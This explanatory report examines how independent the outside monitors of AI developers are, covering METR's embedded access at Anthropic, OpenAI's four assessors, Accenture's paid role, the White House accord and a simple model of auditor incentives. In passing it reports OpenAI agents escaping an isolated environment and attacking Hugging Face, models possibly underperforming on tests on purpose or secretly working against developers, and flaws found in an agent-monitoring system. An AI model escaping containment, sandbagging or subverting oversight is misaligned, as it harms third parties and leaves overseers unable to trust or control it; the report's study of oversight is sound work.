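# Independence of third-party monitors and auditors for AI developers' commitments

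## What makes a monitor of an AI developer independent?

In third-party monitoring, people outside an AI company check whether it keeps its public promises about the safety of its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build the most capable models. Since 2023, many of them have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, most recently, slow down. The public can't see most of this work, so it has to rely on what the company or a monitor reports.

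On 29 September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House accord, a two-page voluntary agreement under which each will use an independent external auditor or evaluator. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that in early December they agreed to hire one by the end of the year, with no deadline for the auditor to finish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the signatories set up no common government-appointed auditor, so each company must find its own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that critics see in private auditing the same conflicts of interest that have troubled accounting, and want state regulation instead. Their alternative raises the question of whether a monitor would be more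 credible if a court, regulator or other neutral body chose and supervised it.

### What developers promise

Safety frameworks, which came first, set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what its developer will do on finding them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company tests each model for abilities such as copying itself or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level, and the company holds the model back until it has safeguards to match that level. By February 2025, at least eight companies had policies of this kind, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

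A risk report applies that thinking to a company's current models. It is a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger they pose. In its summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging human efforts was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Security commitments are more concrete. Anthropic promised to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices, form an executive risk council and build an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

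The newest promises concern the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models, partly because AI now does much of the work of building its successors. He defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm this. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access much like an employee's. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits, audits and embedded evaluators.

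Some of these promises are much easier to check than others, even from inside the company. A monitor with inside access could check whether a sweep of the offices took place. But "adequate time" doesn't specify a number, so a monitor who wanted to fault a company for taking too little would first have to persuade readers of a standard.

The White House accord also promises four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

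### Why public information is not enough

An outsider can check whether the wording of a published commitment has changed. In May 2025, Obsolete compared versions of Anthropic's framework and found that one commitment was missing. In the 2023 version, Anthropic had committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, the current version contained thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Its main version history did not mention the removal, although a marked-up PDF on the same page did. A journalist could find the change because both versions were public, but nobody outside the company can check the office sweeps this way.

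Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers' published test results rarely show the exact test conditions, whether the results hold in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They expect the public record to become less complete. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where no outsider can test them. Developers already withhold details about chemical and biological threats for fear of instructing criminals. A capable model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, in which case its answers alone would mislead the tester.

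Some of the secrecy is reasonable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. (A monitor would need those same details to check a promise about pace.) The company therefore gives evaluators deep access, and in exchange they share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's account instead of the developer's.

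### Testing a model, reviewing a report, auditing conduct

People often use "audit" for several different jobs that outsiders do at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and audits. Verification determines whether a specific claim or commitment is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation behind it. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that ends in an assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

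Testing models is the most familiar job for a third-party monitor. In September 2026, METR published a summary of the tests it had run on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the company secures the model properly or listens to its own safety staff.

Reviewers of a risk report judge whether the developer's argument holds up. METR (2026) did this for the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. METR then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences between the two versions.

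An audit of conduct checks whether the company did what it said it would. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* defines this job narrowly, as an independent outsider assessing whether a developer is complying with its own safety framework. To check the office sweeps, such an auditor would want dates, equipment records and a talk with whoever carried them out. The closest example in practice is the team of six METR staff who began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 and may publish on the company's practices as well as its models.

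Few audits have examined AI developers' conduct. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks covered compliance with safety frameworks. Eleven months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In December, the White House announced an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and a company could read that wording as a request for model tests alone.

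The difference between auditing a model and auditing a developer's governance also affects who can do the work. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model depend on scarce specialists and go out of date quickly, because attack methods and the models themselves keep changing. Findings about governance (who can stop a release, who hears about a failed test) go out of date slowly, and auditors can use established methods to produce them. A regulator that wanted to appoint monitors could staff governance audits long before it could staff model tests.

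### Six powers

People usually call a monitor "independent" when the company does not pay it. Payment is one of six powers over a monitor, and different parties often hold these powers. The other five are selecting the monitor, setting the scope of its work, granting it access, controlling publication and dismissing it.

One aspect of independence is how the evaluator is selected. Anthropic has proposed rules under which a developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. The developer would still hire the evaluator but would have less say over which one.

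METR's case shows that payment alone reveals little about a monitor's independence. Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations and public money. But Anthropic chose METR and decides which Anthropic systems METR may see. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* also reports non-cash support from developers, who gave METR computing credits for its early research.

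A narrow scope can limit a monitor that is otherwise independent. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its November agreement with OpenAI covers only the one large training run that OpenAI agreed to show it. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments.

Government testers are paid with public money and are not chosen by developers, but they too need developers to give them access to models. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence or preclearance, so a company can decline without breaking any rule.

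Two monitors at the same company can have different rights to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR does not. METR had less freedom with its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies approved which non-public information could appear. Public employees may disclose no more than private monitors do. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release its framework for vetting new models, and that only companies that chose to take part would know the details.

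A developer's power to dismiss a monitor can limit the monitor's independence, even if the monitor is unpaid, and this power is easy to overlook. Anthropic admitted METR under a commitment that Amodei describes as voluntary and unilateral, and he is still asking governments to make such access compulsory. A fixed term can have the same effect less visibly. The evaluator Apollo Research has four months inside OpenAI, after which OpenAI can decline to renew without giving a reason.

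The powers to select and dismiss the monitor matter most, because whoever holds them can renegotiate the other terms. A monitor with generous terms on scope and publication will be more hesitant to use them if the company can soon end the arrangement. Payment matters largely for the same reason, since the company can stop it.

### Retained and appointed monitors

A retained monitor is one that the developer chooses and can dismiss, whether or not the developer pays for it. An appointed monitor is one that a neutral body chooses, supervises and can remove. A neutral body here means a court, regulator, standards body or common fund that does not gain from a favourable report. In their pure forms, the two types differ on all six powers.

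| Power | Purely retained monitor | Purely appointed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks | The neutral body picks |
| Payment | The developer pays from its own budget | A public budget or common fund pays |
| Scope | The developer agrees it by contract | The neutral body writes the mandate |
| Access | The developer consents, item by item | The developer has a duty to open its records |
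| Publication | The developer approves the text | The monitor or the neutral body decides |
| Dismissal | The developer ends the arrangement | Only the neutral body can remove the monitor |

Most real arrangements fall between retained and appointed monitoring. METR is a retained monitor at Anthropic but, like an appointed one, it receives outside money and is not subject to a veto. The government testers are appointed monitors but need the developer's consent for access. Under Anthropic's proposed assignment system, a developer would hire a monitor that it had not wholly chosen.

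Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside large banks. Both work among the staff and see internal records, but the comparison fails on selection and dismissal, because a bank does not choose its examiner and cannot dismiss one. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect.

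Public authorities are not always neutral either, because a government that wants its own companies to win benefits from a favorable report. Before Trump signed the June order, he worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China, and the final text shortened the review period from up to 90 days to 30.

### Vigilance, style and incentives

Retained and appointed monitors could differ in how thoroughly they investigate, how they treat the company, and what they stand to gain or lose by reporting bad news.

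Independence does not make a monitor vigilant. Vigilance is how hard a monitor looks for violations, measured by the share of real violations it detects. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest level it could rule out significant deception. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, and changing who appoints the auditor would not by itself make them feasible.

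A monitor's style can be confrontational or cooperative. A confrontational monitor expects the company to resist, and relies on surprise visits, demands for documents and public criticism. A cooperative one negotiates and advises. Anthropic's arrangement with METR leans towards cooperation, since staff may share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Either type of monitor can adopt either style, although a retained monitor who antagonises the company risks losing the job.

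A monitor's incentives are whatever it gains or loses by what it reports: fees, the next contract, continued access, a later job at the company, legal liability and its own reputation. These incentives can keep a monitor from reporting what it detects. Suppose a developer breaks ten commitments in a year. One monitor detects eight of these but reports only three because it hopes to have its contract renewed. Another detects five and reports all five, so it tells the public more despite detecting less. A monitor's credibility, meaning how far a clean report should lower a reader's suspicion, therefore depends on both how well it detects broken commitments and whether it reports them.

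### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. A monitor is independent in fact if the company's wishes do not affect its findings, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that they do.

Rules can mostly govern only whether a monitor appears independent, because nobody can inspect its motives. Anthropic's four conditions for its evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent auditor shopping, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Several of their co-authors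 work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, so readers might want the same disclosure from them. A monitor could meet all four of Anthropic's conditions and still hold its position only because the company chose it.

A monitor can have one kind of independence without the other. An appointed monitor with no financial conflict of interest may still come to see the company's problems as the company does, after months of relying on its staff for every document. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has the opposite problem. It studies the inner workings of AI models, and its main audience under the agreement is OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi recounts, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well publish exactly what they find, but readers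 who know about the offer can't rule out that the prospect of another one softened the report.

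## Who chooses, pays and admits the monitors of AI developers today?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the monitors now working inside them. Both companies announced their terms in the autumn of 2026, and four others have promised under the White House accord to hire auditors too. The terms vary widely on what a monitor may see and publish, but are nearly the same on who picks the monitor.

### Two promises of employee-like access

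In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer, not only Anthropic, to admit embedded evaluators who could verify a promise to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which the evaluators' job is to verify that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

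The training process matters because a company that breaks a promise about pace does so in training runs and unreleased models, long before a product reaches the public. An evaluator who tested only finished models would discover the breach late, if at all.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise on 12 September, according to thezvi. It followed the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts the episode. The two companies' detailed terms came later and were very different.

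### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The last exclusion could matter for promises about pace, since a better architecture can improve a model without using more computing power.

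Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Infobae reports that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings in METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

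METR's terms are the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has told SecureBio that it will consider granting wider access and publication rights after the review. Because an evaluator moves up only after Anthropic has read its work, a new evaluator has some reason to soften its criticism.

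Reports under older terms kept appearing after the new terms began. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to write before the new system existed. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

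### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator a month earlier, on 18 September: Accenture, a consulting firm with a large business in helping other companies adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, and will also assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. The reported tasks do not include checking whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

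Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*.

Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly, but it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying because neither exists yet. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree on how evaluations should eventually be funded.

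Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After a damaging report on Claude, Accenture could lose evaluation work and find it harder to sell Claude projects to its clients.

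Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That weakens its motive to favour Anthropic over a rival, but not its motive to reassure customers about AI in general. The firm has relevant expertise. In January 2026 it announced that it would buy Faculty, a British company with more than 400 AI specialists that already worked on safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Faculty is due to take on Anthropic's model evaluations and adversarial testing.

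The arrangement fits badly with Anthropic's own condition that an evaluator should not depend on it for money. So far, Anthropic has responded by using both paid and unpaid evaluators and giving more freedom to METR, which it does not pay. In October, only METR had top-tier access, and all the other partnerships had narrower access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has commissioned outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. On 16 November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls embedded assessors. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

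Each assessor has a narrow question to answer. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. It is to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR may study only one training run, OpenAI's largest in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. A second METR assessment, on how OpenAI monitors its models, still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire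 will analyse what happens inside models during training.

Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest to an audit of conduct. Transluce would spend about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models, but so far this is only a shared intention.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can restrict a monitor without a veto. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI and publish two reports. They will have access to relevant code, datasets and training records, and they can query intermediate versions of models. Their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, risky for security or commercially valuable, but it has agreed not to withhold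 anything merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also selects the employees with whom Apollo may talk, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it, such as that a team ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

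These rules matter most for detecting broken commitments. A model's behaviour leaves records that an assessor can search, but the only evidence of a decision to skip a test may be a few people's memories and messages. Those people may not be on the approved list, and an employee who must tell the company before speaking has good reason to keep quiet. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

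Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's September promise, which one of them, Tomek Korbak, described as an "awkward overpromise". thezvi welcomed the four choices and the investigations, but judged that short pilots with limited contact let monitors see much less than an employee could.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask for formal statements about things they learn informally.

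OpenAI is right that standards are missing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and that outside evaluators often get limited information and little time. But standards were also missing a month earlier, when Anthropic let its staff talk to METR's people as they would to colleagues. Without a standard, each company can choose its own terms, and OpenAI chose tighter terms than Anthropic did.

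### Bargaining over publication

In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the deal, METR had requested private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

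Some of the conflict is real and would arise with any monitor. A second person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters also reported that the companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, CNA, 2026). A neutral body that appointed a monitor would face the same problem and need its own confidentiality rules.

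The pilot that CNA describes ran from 21 July to 11 August, before any of the autumn's promises. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found several flaws in the system. OpenAI had both accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

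Between July and November, METR worked under or agreed to four different sets of terms at the two companies, so a reader who sees its name on a report needs to check which terms applied.

### The auditors promised to the White House

The accord is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

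The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls, Stan reported. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

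The companies will hire their auditors a month before the audit standards have to exist. The standards are also internal, so each company will write the rules for its own audit. An auditor that starts in December could usefully spend the first month commenting on the draft standards, but it would then be auditing rules it had helped to write.

The commitments set dates but let each company decide whom to hire, on what terms and for how long. A company could keep its promise by hiring a large accounting firm, a nonprofit such as METR or a consultancy that also sells the company's products.

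The White House list of deadlines names no auditors. Two of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, already have outsiders they could put forward. OpenAI has linked its four assessors to the accord, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* treated Anthropic as having fulfilled the accord by admitting METR. It is unclear whether the White House would count METR or OpenAI's assessors as the promised auditors. OpenAI's assessors in particular have research questions to answer but no standard to apply.

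### Who holds the six powers

The table shows who mainly holds each power in the four arrangements. "Open" means that the published commitments and dates do not establish who does.

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Payment | Outside donors, with free model use from developers | Developer | Mixed: METR takes no fee, Apollo normally charges one | Developer, as the party hiring |
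| Scope | Shared: covers risks, incidents and practices | Shared: covers models and safeguards | Mostly developer: one narrow question each | Open |
| Access | Developer: broad, with three exclusions | Developer: narrower than METR's | Developer: chosen models, records and staff | Open |
| Publication | Mostly monitor: no veto, defined redactions | Narrower rights than METR's | Shared: assessors publish, OpenAI can redact evidence | Open |
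| Dismissal | Developer | Developer, as the client | Developer: short pilots that it need not renew | Open |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most independent of the four because of who pays and who controls publication, but METR is still a retained monitor, like all the others. No court, regulator or standards body holds any of the powers in any column. The auditors under the accord could be more or less independent than METR, depending on contracts that the companies have yet to sign or publish.

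### The case against METR

The debate over whether a retained monitor can be independent has centred on METR because it has the strongest terms. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, published an attack on the arrangement on 16 September, four days after Altman's promise and a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and unable to stay if Anthropic wants it gone.

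Gyges first raises social ties that METR itself had disclosed. Some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw, as would one whose bosses had that kind of history with the client's management. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. This rule is weaker than the accountant's because the person with the conflict can carry on.

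Having a neutral body appoint evaluators would not by itself make them independent of AI developers. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those people learned how at the companies that build the models. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. A regulator hiring evaluators next year would recruit from the same small group, although it could set stricter rules on who evaluates which company.

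METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies meter and sell the use of their models, and Gyges objects that they are worth cash, possibly millions of dollars. Some of this access is unavoidable, since nobody can test a model without using it. But Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several companies also provide it for research when METR isn't evaluating anything. This research access is more awkward, because a company could withdraw it without affecting METR's evaluations.

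METR's donors are the most complicated part of the dispute. Gyges focuses on Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation whose main funders hold a stake in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes having no proof.

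A cruder version of the claim spread widely on social media the same month. According to this version, METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose family moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

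METR's funding looks more diverse by its own account. Its first large sum, about $17 million for its part of a joint project with RAND, came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not name Coefficient Giving as a supporter, although its list ends with "many others".

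METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Barnes earlier wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The stated rule doesn't mention investors, the subject of Gyges's complaint.

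Anthropic's share price affects METR's budget only indirectly, through a foundation, a grantmaker and, in the RAND case, another institute, and a METR researcher who softened a finding could hardly expect a grant to follow. Evaluators' wider dependence on the success of AI companies is harder to dismiss as a reason for distrust. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says that the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Evaluators as a group, including those that no company has ever paid, may therefore have more to spend if the companies they examine do well.

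The other approach is to charge the company openly. Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. OpenAI likewise never ties assessors' pay to whether their results are positive or negative, according to the marketing blog Stan Ventures. Such rules remove the direct reward for a favourable report, but a company can still decide whether to order another one.

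METR's small size is also a problem. Gyges counts about 35 employees at METR, few of whom work directly on evaluations, and thousands at Anthropic. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so the six researchers given access at Anthropic are equal to roughly a quarter of that number. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people with an employee's access will also get an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their time keeping up. He would judge the scheme by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

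More money may not fix this quickly. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, which she has blamed partly on soaring pay at AI companies. If all six signatories of the accord look for auditors in the same month, they will compete for the same people.

Gyges ranks the last objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes, as the least important. It is also the one the October terms addressed least. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but did not give METR a right to continued access. Gyges argues that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight. METR had faced the same problem in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, where a reader pointed to a footnote acknowledging that any of the four participating companies could have left silently.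 If Anthropic ended METR's access now, the public would probably hear of it because both sides announced the arrangement, but METR would have no power to regain access.

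## How does being hired by the company under review change what a monitor reports?

METR, like every other monitor now working inside an AI developer, can stay only as long as the developer allows it. That gives it a reason to judge the company leniently even if nobody asks it to. Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem in financial auditors and credit rating agencies, whose clients usually choose and pay them.

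### The cost of an honest report

Suppose that a monitor discovers a broken commitment. If it reports the violation, it may lose the contract. If it issues a clean report instead, it keeps the contract but risks exposure later. A monitor that cared only about money would report the violation when

q × L ≥ p × δf / (1 − δ)

- f is the monitor's yearly fee.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year.
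- p is the chance that an adverse report loses the contract.
- q is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report.
- L is the monitor's loss on exposure, including damages, other clients and reputation.

The left-hand side is the expected cost of lying, and the right-hand side is the expected cost of honesty. A contract that renews every year is worth δf next year, δ²f the year after, and so on, for a total of δf/(1 − δ).

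If a monitor earns a recurring fee of $5 million and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future fees are worth $45 million today. If an adverse report has an even chance of losing the contract, reporting honestly has an expected loss of half that, or $22.5 million. If a false report has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, the monitor must stand to lose at least $225 million when caught for honesty to be as profitable as lying. These numbers, like those in the later calculations, are illustrative and not estimates. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) describes a smaller penalty, in which a jury held the auditors of Miniscribe, a company that had falsified its accounts, liable to investors for $200 million.

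A fee of $5 million is high for an AI audit but plausible. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. With a fee of $500,000 a year, the required loss drops to $22.5 million.

The chance of exposure may well be lower than one in ten. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats test scores as stand-ins for abilities that customers can't assess directly. Customers are even less able to check a report on whether a company skipped an internal review.

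Counting the whole fee overstates the temptation, because a monitor that loses a client also saves the cost of serving it. If four-fifths of the fee covers such costs, the monitor needs to risk only $45 million. But competition for clients can make a contract more valuable to keep. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the economist Linda DeAngelo's argument that auditors bid below cost in the first year and recover the loss from later fees. An auditor that loses the client early also loses the chance to recover that money. Capable AI evaluators are scarce now, so they have less need to underbid and could find other work for their staff.

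The person who signs the report may face a stronger temptation than the firm. When the drugstore chain Phar-Mor collapsed in 1992, its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed $985 million of overstated earnings. Investors who sued the firm said that the partner in charge was eager to win business because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing for selling too few of its services. His pay depended on sales, while the firm faced the lawsuit. The fee at stake, f, also includes sales of other services, so for Accenture it would include revenue from any Claude projects it might lose.

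Apollo and OpenAI ban pay that depends on results, so a monitor's findings shouldn't affect its current fee, but they could still affect whether the company hires it again. Brundage and colleagues go further at the third of their four levels of assurance, requiring that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

Having a neutral body assign the monitor lowers p. If a regulator picks the monitor and the developer can't dismiss it, the monitor won't lose its contract over an adverse report, and the right-hand side falls to almost zero. Even if the developer kept a 5% chance of getting the monitor removed, perhaps by lobbying the regulator, the required loss would fall from $225 million to $22.5 million. A pooled fund does less on its own, because p doesn't change if the developer still chooses who receives the money. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both how environmental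 auditors were selected and how they were paid.

### When the monitor takes no fee

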